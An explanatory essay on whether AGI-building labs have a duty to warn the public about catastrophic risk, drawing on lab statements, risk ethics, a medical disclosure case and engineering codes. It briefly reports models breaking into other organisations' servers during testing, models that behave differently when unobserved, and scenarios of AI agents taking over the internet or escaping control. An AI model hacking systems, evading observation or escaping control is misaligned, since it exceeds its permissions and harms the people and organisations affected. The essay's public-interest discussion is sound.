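# Whether AI labs that aim to build AGI have a duty to warn the public about catastrophic risk

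## What the labs say they are building, and what a duty to warn would ask of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The companies that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of them say they are working toward AGI or something beyond it. The chief executives of three of these labs have also publicly endorsed the view that AI could lead to human extinction.

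A duty to warn is an obligation to tell people about a danger they face, so that they can protect themselves or object. What the labs have already said partly determines whether a company that aims to build AGI, and fears it could cause a catastrophe, owes the public a warning, and how much the company would have to say.

### The aims, in the companies' words

OpenAI has stated its aim most directly. Its Charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and that the company will "attempt to directly build" it. It also makes the unusual promise that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages another person's affairs and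 must put that person's interests first. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI says it expects AGI to bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Its chief executive restated the mission in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which counts preventing catastrophic harm among the company's responsibilities and gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen.

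Google DeepMind states a milder mission in *Finding humour in AI*, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Elsewhere it traces its origin to a 2010 attempt to build general AI systems and expects that AGI could "ultimately" drive one of the greatest transformations in history. Its parent company, Google (2025), defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and said that it could arrive within the coming years. That same week, Google DeepMind (2025) sorted the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), accidents, and structural risks, which arise from how many people and systems interact.

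Anthropic prefers the phrase "transformative AI". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, gives the company's mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition" through that technology. Anthropic calls its own position peculiar because it believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, yet develops it. It explains this as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. This race argument recurs throughout the debate.

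Meta says it aims to go beyond AGI and build superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring it "to everyone" and conceded that it would raise "novel safety concerns". In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, from August 2026, he found it surprising that so much talk from AI developers was "filled with doom". He saw the greater danger in a few institutions holding the technology, though his list of concerns ends with the need for humanity to keep control of superintelligence so that it does not endanger us.

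xAI is the least forthcoming of the five today. Elon Musk said at its launch in July 2023 that the plan was "to build a good AGI" (Fortune, 2023). The company has since become SpaceXAI, a SpaceX division formed in May 2026, according to Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI* (2026). Its current description of itself, *Understand the Universe*, gives its mission as building AI tools that help researchers, and mentions neither AGI nor any danger.

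### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed, along with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, two co-founders of xAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, and their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

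*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the letter. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had until then voiced their worries only in private. If that is right, some of the people building the technology had been gravely worried about it without telling the public. Hendrycks also came close to asserting a duty to warn when he wrote to the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (quoted in Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). That presumably means somebody ought to tell the public, though Hendrycks ran a nonprofit and was not speaking for any lab.

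Some of the early replies were critical. Roose reported sceptics who thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat and who worried more about biased and incorrect answers. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much, given that AI, unlike a tsunami, is something people choose to make. She quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who compared the signatories to people shouting about a monster to distract from what they were already doing, such as taking data and wasting energy. Both complaints bear on a duty to warn, because Bender doubts that the warning is honest and Goudarzi asks what an honest person would do after giving it.

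### What counts as a warning

A public warning is a statement addressed to everyone exposed to a danger. Most product warnings let people protect themselves. For example, a patient who reads the leaflet can decide not to take the pill. A warning about AGI will seldom work this way, because an extinction would kill people who had never used a chatbot along with everyone else. Most of its value must therefore lie in giving people the chance to object, like a notice that somebody plans to build a chemical works upstream.

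Four other acts are easy to mistake for warning. One is reporting an incident that has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta followed in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Zuckerberg's August essay came only days after the Meta hack (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). Such reports are good evidence for a warning, but a company could report every break-in promptly and never tell anyone that it expects its later systems to be far more dangerous. A duty to warn can also apply before anything has gone wrong.

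Whistleblowing is when an insider goes outside the normal chain of command to disclose danger or wrongdoing in an organisation. It assumes the organisation would rather keep quiet, whereas a company can fulfil a duty to warn by warning the public itself. The two overlap when a company says too little and an employee discloses the rest. Current and former lab employees had this situation in mind in the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

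Warning the public about a danger is different from lobbying a government for regulation. Altman did both in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and called for regulation. OpenAI (2026) likewise opened a public policy agenda with its mission. The difference is clearer in two texts that Hinton and Bengio both signed, because someone could accept the first and reject the second. The 2023 sentence warns of a danger without specifying a remedy. Signatories of the October 2025 statement demanded a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

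A person can refuse to do the work without warning anyone. Hinton did both, leaving Google in May 2023 and explaining that he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers. Amodei warns about them but continues the work. OpenAI wrote a conditional refusal into its Charter. If a project that shares its values and its concern for safety comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI could keep that promise without telling the public anything about danger.

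### Four questions that any such duty must answer

Anyone who claims that the labs have a duty to warn people has to specify who owes that duty, to whom, what they must say and what triggers it.

The company, its executives and its researchers could each owe a duty to warn, but they differ in what they know and control. A researcher may see a worrying test result months before outsiders do but has no power over what the company publishes. An executive has that power, while the company holds the money and outlasts them both. The people who signed in 2023 did so as individuals, even though the list gives their employers, so Altman's signature does not settle what OpenAI as a firm has told anybody. The fiduciary promise in OpenAI's Charter seems a better basis for a corporate duty, since trustees ordinarily have to tell beneficiaries what bears on their interests. But OpenAI spells out the promise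 as a commitment to minimise conflicts of interest and does not mention disclosure in that passage.

The possible audiences are the public, governments, investors and users. Governments can regulate, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris in the month of the extinction statement. Investors, who have money at stake, learn of risks from a prospectus, the document that sets out what might go wrong with the shares a company is offering. Users see product documentation. None of these audiences is the same as everyone at risk. Anthropic comes closest to erasing the distinction. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it counts anyone affected by its technology or actions as a "user", which by its own account of the stakes would be all of humanity. But on the same page it says it strives to tell "policymakers and civil society", a much smaller group,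 what it sees at the frontier.

A sufficient warning seems to need five things: the harm, its probability, what remains unknown, why the work continues, and what the audience can do. The 2023 sentence names the harm and ranks it beside pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives no probability and omits the other three. Hendrycks told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the details. Brevity probably did help to gather so many signatures, but it left the public with less information.

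Later statements fill some of the gaps. Anthropic explains why it continues the work by calling it a "calculated bet". Google DeepMind's long 2025 safety paper was much more detailed about precautions, but it did not specifically say how AGI might lead to human extinction, as Fortune (2025) observed. Amodei went further in September 2026, when he said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He specified a harm, a timeframe and a condition, but gave the public little idea of what to do in response.

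The trigger for the duty is perhaps the hardest of these matters to settle. It could be belief in the risk, in which case the leaders who signed in 2023 were already bound by then. It could also be evidence, such as a model breaking out of a test, or the nearness of AGI itself. Companies can write such triggers. OpenAI's Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for helping a rival. A similar trigger for warning the public would be subject to disagreements about what AGI is and when it will arrive. OpenAI measures AGI by economically valuable work and Google by cognitive tasks, and a system might meet one definition before the other. Within a single lab, Legg's median forecast is 2028, while Hassabis said in March 2025 that AGI would probably take another five to ten years, so both could follow the same rule in good faith and warn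 the public years apart.

A duty to warn must also specify how likely the harm has to be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, far more than society tolerates from any product without a warning. But nobody can measure that chance the way an engineer measures the failure rate of a valve, and a rule that covered any imaginable catastrophe would have companies warning about everything.

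### The positions, and why the labs' own words have not settled the matter

People take four positions on these questions. Some argue that builders must warn the public because anyone who creates a danger for others without asking them owes them at least the knowledge of it. Others place the duty on individual researchers, whose expertise and inside knowledge oblige them as professionals, whatever their employer prefers to say. Opponents deny any duty to warn the public because they think the danger is too speculative, governments are a better audience, or public alarm is itself harmful. A fourth group answers Goudarzi's question by saying that a warning is not enough, and that anyone who really believes the danger is this large should stop building.

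AI labs already talk about danger so much that it may seem odd to argue about whether they have a duty to warn. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that he could not understand why AI companies' disclosures drew so little attention. He compared them to the carmaker Chrysler announcing that some of its trucks crept over the speed limit when they thought nobody was watching, and that no one was sure why. Some people even took the disclosures for clever marketing. By September 2026, two former Anthropic safety researchers were complaining in public that the existential threats still received too little attention.

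Clark's puzzle can be read in two ways. Perhaps the labs have warned the public and the public has not listened, in which case the labs may have met their duty. Or perhaps what they have published does not amount to a warning, because it is unclear, leaves out what people need to judge it, or is addressed to someone else. Altman wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not by the labs alone. Voters can hardly make those decisions if all they have read about the danger is a 22-word sentence. The question of audience is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's remark about building one of the most dangerous technologies in history is as frank as anything a lab has published, and anyone can read it, but it appears in a document that the company says it wrote primarily for Claude, its AI model.

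## The case that those who build a technology they think dangerous must tell the public

The argument for a duty to warn starts from what the labs are doing, what they believe about it and what they know that other people do not. In numbered premises it goes like this:

1. By building AGI, the companies expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe.
2. They believe that the risk is serious.
3. They know more about it than the people they expose.
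4. A warning would cost them little beside the harm.
5. Anyone who exposes others to a risk under those conditions owes them a warning.

So the companies owe the public a warning. Advocates usually leave the fifth premise unstated, but the argument needs it because the other four only describe the companies' situation, not what they owe.

### Exposing people to a risk without asking them

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has done much of the work on when one person may put another at risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to harm by others, meaning a right that can be overridden. Professional risk analysts weigh total risks against total benefits, but Hansson rejects this because a large enough gain for one person could then justify any danger to another. He also rejects a rule that nobody may endanger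 you unless you personally come out ahead, which would ban cars, since strangers' driving endangers you without benefiting you. He settles on a rule in between, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Driving more or less passes this test, because drivers put one another at similar risk and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AGI passes less easily, because people who never use it would share the danger and might gain little. If AGI benefited all of humanity, as OpenAI promises, the arrangement might still work to everyone's advantage, but nobody can judge that without knowing how large the danger is. Hansson does not himself derive a duty of disclosure, but he does say that whoever puts a Ms Smith at risk must justify exposing *her*, and that showing the risk is acceptable overall is not enough.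 It is hard to see how a company could justify the risk to Ms Smith if she doesn't know it exists.

A common objection is that a right against risk would forbid almost everything. Hansson concedes that if people needed each other's actual consent, anyone could veto anyone else's car or coal stove, which would produce "a society of stalemates". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can specify how large a risk must be to count. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that we may impose some risks only with consent and others without it. Most people surely live this way, but this view doesn't settle which risks require consent.

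A duty to warn is much less vulnerable to this objection than a duty to obtain consent, because telling eight billion people about a danger doesn't give any of them a veto. The duty still needs a threshold, since people don't want a warning about every small risk, such as the risk from each passing car. But any reasonable threshold would cover a risk that the builders themselves rank alongside nuclear war.

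A lab might also deny that it imposes the risk, because its rivals would build AGI anyway. Hansson leaves it open whether "risking" an outcome means raising its probability or only contributing to its cause, and a lab that builds AGI at least contributes. In any case, the argument about rivals is a reason to build AGI, but gives no obvious reason to keep quiet about the danger. A lab also cannot excuse itself by saying that nothing has gone wrong so far. Smith, writing on risks that never turn into harm, observes that the person in danger, or a bystander, could still have been entitled to use force to prevent the act. If so, the act was wrong even though it injured no one.

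### What the builders believe, and what they ought to foresee

Believing that an act is dangerous changes the kind of fault involved. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, borrows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is creating one unknowingly when one should have known. Her example is someone who burns the brush off his field in a dry summer. He is negligent if it never occurs to him that the fire could spread, and reckless if he realizes it could and lights the match anyway. Either way, he is responsible for the damage beyond his own land, even though he didn't intend it.

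Scientists have sometimes claimed to be exempt from responsibility for the consequences of their work. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, argued in the early atomic age that nothing should handicap the pursuit of knowledge, which would leave politicians or ethicists to worry about the results. Heather Douglas replies that knowledge does not outrank everything else, since we do not hand over children for chemical testing, however much scientists might learn from it. She adds that outsiders cannot take over the work of foreseeing consequences, because researchers make many of the important choices during the research, and a published report may not show them. A defence lawyer may keep a client's past crimes secret because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them, but scientists work under no such system. If society built one, she argues, scientists would lose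 most of their freedom to decide what to study.

AI companies face the same choice, and would mostly like to decide for themselves what to build. Douglas asks scientists to think about possible harms and make sure that the good outweighs them, but she does not say in that argument that they must tell the public. A popular version of the argument, Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, calls it reckless to recognise a plausible harm and do nothing about it, and a lab with a large safety team is plainly doing something. But the safety team cannot justify to other people the risk that remains after its work. Douglas notes that justifying a risk becomes contentious when it falls on people who had no part in the decision. AGI would put nearly everybody in that position, and including them in the decision would require at least a warning.

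Another reason to ask for the warning in advance is that after an extinction, nobody would be left to blame anyone or collect compensation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Forge's *The Responsible Scientist* extends responsibility to foreseen and foreseeable outcomes and separates backward-looking responsibility, which arises after an event, from forward-looking responsibility. Most law and most ordinary blame are backward-looking, but only forward-looking responsibility could do any good in the case of extinction.

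### What the public cannot find out for itself

The labs know more than the public about how unreleased models behave, what the labs themselves plan to do, and how worried their staff are. But they have no special knowledge of the probability of extinction. Bengio says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody, including the labs, currently knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend.

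Not knowing how to make the technology safe does not excuse the labs from warning the public. Outsiders badly need to hear that the labs don't know, and it means more coming from the labs than from their critics. Hansson observes that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk in using a complex technology. A company that publishes its reassuring test results but not its doubts leaves the public uninformed about that risk.

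The democratic argument builds on this gap in knowledge. Voters cannot reward or punish a policy on a danger they have never heard of, and legislators are unlikely to restrict it. Yoshua Bengio describes AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on everyone while the company keeps the profit, and compares it with fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide. He also doubts that developers can be trusted to judge their own case, because a team facing this much uncertainty can easily convince itself that it will solve the problem in time. Some people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. He answers that a democracy has many discussions at once, and that nobody would stop discussing climate change in order to discuss child labour.

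How little the public knows is disputed. Gabriel Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of AGI or of extinction risk from it. Alfour designed a campaign to address those risks, so he has a stake in this claim. But if he is even roughly right, the 2023 statement on extinction risk did not reach most of the people it concerned.

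The democratic argument does not cover most of the people whom a Californian company might endanger, because they cannot vote in California or anywhere else in the United States. Their claim to a warning has to rest on something like the right Hansson describes, which does not depend on where a person lives.

### What the stated aim adds

The argument applies well to a company that is trying to build AGI and thinks AGI could be catastrophic. Considering a company that lacks either the aim or the belief shows how much each contributes to the argument.

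A lab that pursues AGI and sincerely considers it harmless could not warn the public of danger without lying. But Feinberg counts hasty scrutiny and wilful blindness to the size of a risk as forms of negligence. A lab whose competitors' chief executives have signed a statement about extinction has had fair notice that it should investigate. It owes the public a serious inquiry and an honest account of why it disagrees.

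Bengio believes AGI is dangerous but does not aim to build it. In the essay he writes as an academic who had taken a public stand "to warn the public" and was then chairing an international scientific report on AI safety. An outside scholar who sees a catastrophe coming probably ought to speak up, just as somebody who sees smoke in a forest ought to call the fire brigade. But he owes the public less than someone building the technology does, because he shares the duty with everyone else who can see the danger and has no risk of his own making to justify.

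A firm that neither builds a dangerous technology nor believes it is building one has no duty to warn the public about catastrophic risk. For example, a company that sells appointment software to dentists owes its customers only the ordinary product warnings.

The duty to warn comes from doing dangerous work, together with believing that it is dangerous or culpably failing to notice. Bengio shares the lab's belief, but the lab also does the dangerous work. A company that only wants to sell a better coding assistant, but believes its next model could escape human control, endangers people just as much as a lab that aims to build AGI. Someone who announces that he will build AGI, but has no money and only one old computer, endangers nobody, so his aim alone does not give him the duty.

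Aiming to build AGI can strengthen the duty to warn the public. A lab that sets out to build AGI cannot call AGI an accident, even though it does not intend a catastrophe. It can foresee the danger years before any test finds evidence of it, because the danger grows as the project succeeds. The aim may also shift the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues from evolution that general intelligence may be bad for a species in the long run. It concludes that proponents of AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they are not. It does not call for a ban. The evolutionary premise is open to doubt, but the conclusion seems reasonable without it, because the builders chose the project and the rest of the world did not. A lab could hardly meet that burden in public without describing the risks.

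A duty based on a company's stated aims would also have a practical flaw, because the company could escape it by deleting a sentence. xAI no longer mentions AGI when it describes itself, and the change made nobody safer. A duty based only on belief would have a similar flaw, because it would give executives a reason not to think about the danger. A negligence standard avoids this by also covering risks they should have known about.

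### A surgeon's silence about a risk of 1 in 14,000

Courts have had to decide how small a risk can be and still require a warning. The best-known Australian decision on this is the High Court's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. He operated in August 1984 with the required skill and care. Afterwards she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, in which surgery on one eye leads to inflammation in the other, and she lost the sight of her good left eye. The condition followed about 1 in 14,000 such operations, and the risk was slightly higher for patients with an earlier injury like hers. Rogers had not mentioned the risk to her, and he testified that it was not something that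 "came to my mind to mention".

His defence relied on the Bolam principle, an English rule under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. Some reputable practitioners testified that they would not have given the warning either, and others that they would have. The court held that the profession's opinion could not settle the matter. The judges reasoned that a patient's choice is meaningless without the relevant information, and that disclosing a risk usually takes no special medical skill. A doctor must therefore warn of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be "likely to attach significance to it", or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The court allowed an exception, known as therapeutic privilege, when the information itself would harm the patient.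 In Victoria, the tort reforms of 2003 left this approach to information unchanged, according to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024).

Whitaker's questions mattered a good deal. She asked Rogers "incessantly" about complications, and the day before the operation she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it. She never asked whether surgery on one eye could blind the other. The trial judge was not satisfied that Rogers would have had to warn a patient who showed no interest. The High Court did not disturb that finding, though it suggested that the risk might be material to any reasonable person with one good eye. So the case does not establish that surgeons must always mention a 1 in 14,000 risk.

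Suppose a developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, which is lower than some estimates from people inside the labs. That is 1,400 times the surgeon's odds, and the loss would be everyone's life instead of one woman's sight. Even at 1 in 14,000, it is hard to imagine a reasonable person attaching no significance to a risk of everyone dying.

The comparison is weak in several respects, though. Rogers owed Whitaker a duty of care because he was her doctor, and a lab has no such relationship with somebody who has never used its products. One of the judges, Mary Gaudron, partly addressed this difference in a separate opinion, where she saw no basis for treating a doctor's duty to warn as different in nature from any other duty to warn of real and foreseeable risks. But the other five judges did not adopt that passage, and it falls well short of establishing a duty to all of humanity.

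A bigger difference is that Whitaker could have refused the operation, whereas nobody can decline AGI on their own behalf. The trial judge found that she would have refused if Rogers had warned her. The High Court of Australia tied the duty to warn to a choice that the patient was about to make. The public can make a comparable choice only collectively, so the medical case supports a duty to warn the public only if it is combined with the democratic argument. But the public has a stronger complaint in one respect, because Whitaker agreed to an operation she stood to gain from, while most people have not agreed to the development of AGI.

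The surgeon's odds described how often the condition followed a familiar kind of operation, whereas a developer's 10% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. An equally qualified colleague might say 1%. Hansson would class this as a decision under uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate with them, but he does not think such doubts are safe to ignore. He writes that if he had checked a revolver and found it empty, he might say he knew it was unloaded, and he could still reasonably object to somebody pointing it at his head and pulling the trigger. Gaudron's threshold excluded risks that are "far-fetched or fanciful". A company that honestly puts the chance near zero could call the risk fanciful, but one that puts it at 10% hardly could.

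One part of the judgment still applies to AI labs despite all of these differences. The court refused to let doctors decide, by their own custom, what patients needed to know. Likewise, if every lab said little about catastrophic risk, that would not show that saying little was right.

### Barnett's model statement and its price

In 2023 Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, drafted what a lab's warning might say. In *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, on the online forum LessWrong, he pointed out that three of the big labs called misaligned AI a potentially existential threat and went on trying to build AGI. He thought this a very bad idea. But he allowed that some circumstances would make it more reasonable, such as a less careful competitor or a need to study large models in order to control larger ones. He wanted the labs to tell the public and policymakers which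 circumstances they had in mind. In his model statement a lab would say that:

- it is attempting to build AGI, which is very dangerous and could cause human extinction;
- it is doing so because of a specific situation, which the lab has to spell out;
- it wishes it did not have to, but believes that its work reduces the chance of extinction;
- it would stop if it were not in that situation;
- it would strongly consider stopping if it noticed certain things, which the lab has to name and others could verify.

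The last item is the most demanding, because it would let outsiders hold the lab to its word. However, the statement contains no probability. A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggested a less ambitious page that would include one. The page might give the leadership's estimates, such as (with invented figures) a 10% risk of AI killing over a billion people and about a 3% chance that the lab's own AI would do so within five years. The commenter would have accepted optimistic numbers too, because they would at least make the disagreement clear. Even a lab that thinks AGI is safe could therefore publish such a page honestly.

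Other replies disagree about the premise that a warning would do a lab little harm. One reader expected OpenAI to lose a lot of business, and perhaps attract regulators, if it announced a 10% chance of killing a billion people while Meta dismissed the subject as fearmongering. Another answered that Dario Amodei had already given a higher figure in public, with no significant loss to Anthropic that anyone had noticed. This is informal evidence, and a warning on a company's official page might frighten customers more than an interview does. A commenter proposed that labs publish together so that none would be penalized for going first, but worried about antitrust law.

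A large commercial loss might still be small compared with the harm a warning could prevent, but the comparison has to account for the chance that the warning achieves nothing. Suppose there is a 10% risk of losing eight billion people, and a frank warning would reduce that risk by one part in 100,000. The warning would then save 8,000 lives in expectation, and few companies would claim that their reputation was worth more. Opponents of the duty argue that a warning does damage of its own, which this calculation leaves out.

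Another reader replied that OpenAI had already explained itself in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said the upside of AGI was so great that stopping it forever was neither possible nor desirable. The reader admitted that this didn't explain what would make OpenAI stop. Altman did write there that if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, OpenAI "would significantly change our plans", a line quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. But no outsider could tell whether the balance had shifted. The reader's other doubt is harder to answer. Barnett's statement has the labs say they regret their work, but they may not. A lab that is excited about AGI would have to drop the sentence about regret to be honest, and could keep the rest.

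A later reviewer of the post still thought it was solid, did not want a responsible developer to pause on its own, and judged that no lab had yet made the kind of disclosure it called for. One commenter relayed a claim by Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, that the leaders of all the labs had told him roughly what Barnett wanted them to say. If this second-hand claim is true, the labs' leaders were already giving the warning in private.

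### Whether softened language is dishonest

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wrote about this gap between private and public talk in their essay *Lying is cowardice not strategy*. The two founded Leahy's company, Conjecture, in 2022, and Alfour also advises the campaign group ControlAI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In the essay, they describe meeting many people who thought AGI progress should stop but considered a stop infeasible, and so argued for something milder in language that would keep them respectable. Hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is, in their view, lying, whatever the motive. They claim that many lab leaders will say in private that a saner world would halt AGI, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race.

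Leahy and Alfour also thought that softened language harmed people who spoke plainly. When the two called for a halt, others told them that they were in the minority even among people worried about AI. They wanted it to be the norm for people to state their true beliefs about serious matters in public. They accepted that speakers would lose influence at first, and held that people should be honest even when honesty seems to make catastrophe more likely.

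This argument bases the duty on the wrong of misleading people rather than endangering them, as Hansson's does, so the duty would apply to an outside scholar as strongly as to a lab.

Much of the criticism was about the word "lying". When Leahy and Alfour posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that "misleading" would have been accurate. The reader added that someone who would prefer a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without dishonesty, as long as they don't hide the preference. Another commenter, on LessWrong, gave the example of taking iron supplements once a week without mentioning it, which predictably leaves other people with a false belief but which nobody would call a lie.

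The definition does seem too broad, but *Rogers v. Whitaker* suggests limiting the complaint to material beliefs, meaning those to which people would attach significance. Nobody attaches significance to a stranger's supplements, so the complaint would exclude them. Most people would attach a great deal to learning that the head of an AI company thinks the technology might kill them, so it would still cover the executive.

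The essay called the silence of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, the loudest. He replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said catastrophic risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. Another commenter noted that the lab heads had signed the extinction statement, so they could hardly be accused of concealing the danger. He agreed that people who see a catastrophic risk should say so publicly, but not that they should call for a pause, because he did not think a generic pause would be good policy. A lab could likewise warn of the danger without endorsing a particular policy.

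Eli Tyre, another LessWrong commenter, agreed with almost all of the essay's content but disputed its framing. He thought many people in AI governance said true things but left out other beliefs because they sounded too extreme. They might argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a bioweapon, which they did fear, and not mention the stranger possibilities. He would call this lying only if someone asked them directly about AI takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they thought.

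Even that narrower test proved hard to apply. Readers tried it on Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who had told a Senate committee "I don't know" when a senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI. Some thought he had avoided the question, while others thought the senator had mainly asked about timing, which would make his answer fair.

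## The case that the duty falls on individual researchers as professionals

Another argument places the duty to warn on the individual researchers who train the models. On this view, a researcher has a duty to the public because of the work she does, whatever her employer chooses to say. She should normally report a danger to her managers first, then to the authorities, and to the public only if that fails.

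The usual argument that individual researchers have this duty is based on trust. Most people can't inspect a bridge or a neural network, so they rely on those who can. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM 2018) states that computing professionals are "in a position of trust" and therefore owe objective evaluations to the public as well as to employers and users. Douglas asked scientists to foresee harm and weigh it. The professional codes also require them to report it, but are vague about who should receive the report.

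### Whom the codes tell an engineer to notify

The ACM code requires computing professionals to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. The first report presumably goes to the employer, since it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" only if "leaders do not act". The ACM does not specify whether that means calling a regulator, a newspaper or someone else. In the same clause, it warns that capricious or misguided reporting can itself do harm, so professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting.

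Another clause applies specifically to machine learning. Developers should take extraordinary care over its risks, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. They must report major risks to "appropriate parties", which again does not specify the recipient. AGI seems a clear example of a system with unpredictable risks, if Bengio is right that nobody knows how to make AGI behave as intended. A researcher who took the clause literally might have to argue against deployment before warning anyone.

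The ACM also wants computing professionals to foster public understanding of the technology, including its limitations and vulnerabilities. That would cover a lecture on why AI systems are hard to control, but not obviously the results of an internal test, because professionals must also protect trade secrets, research data and other confidential information. The ACM makes an exception for evidence that somebody has violated the law, organisational rules or the ACM's code, but that information may go only to "appropriate authorities". Professionals who decide to break a rule because they think it is unethical should first consider challenging it through existing channels, and must accept responsibility for the consequences.

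The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has the broadest rule. Its members agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The rule does not specify a recipient or require members to go to their employer first, so an engineer could satisfy it by emailing her manager, or could read it as an instruction to tell the public directly. Members also agree to improve society's understanding of emerging technologies, including intelligent systems.

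The most specific rule comes from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). When someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". NSPE (2018) applied this rule to an engineer named Cole and concluded that he should pursue his concerns inside the company and, if he could not resolve them there, notify local, state and federal officials as appropriate. The other authority is therefore a government, and the public learns of the danger only if officials pass it on. The rule makes no exception for an engineer who expects the officials to ignore her.

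The NSPE's code of ethics forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. But it allows them to express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. An AI researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction could probably publish that opinion without revealing her employer's training data or test results. Her competence is more doubtful, because training large models gives her no special insight into the chance of extinction.

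Under the NSPE code, engineers must also avoid statements that omit a material fact. This rule is relevant to the softened language that Leahy and Alfour complained about. An engineer who told a committee only about her milder fears would have some trouble reconciling her testimony with the rule.

An engineer who followed all three codes would report a danger to her employer, then to the government, and would explain the technology to the public in general terms. Only the IEEE rule could require her to tell the public about a specific danger at her own company, and only under one interpretation of it.

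### De George's conditions for going public

Philosophers have tried to work out when an employee may go further than this, and when she must. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whistleblowing, Ethics of* (2022) distinguishes reports inside an organisation, to supervisory authorities, and to the public through the media, and finds that going to the public raises the most ethical questions. According to The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, an employee who does so may break a promise to her employer and a bond of loyalty, and could put her colleagues out of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* describes a rival view on which a job is purely an exchange of money for labour, which would mean that the employee owes no loyalty.

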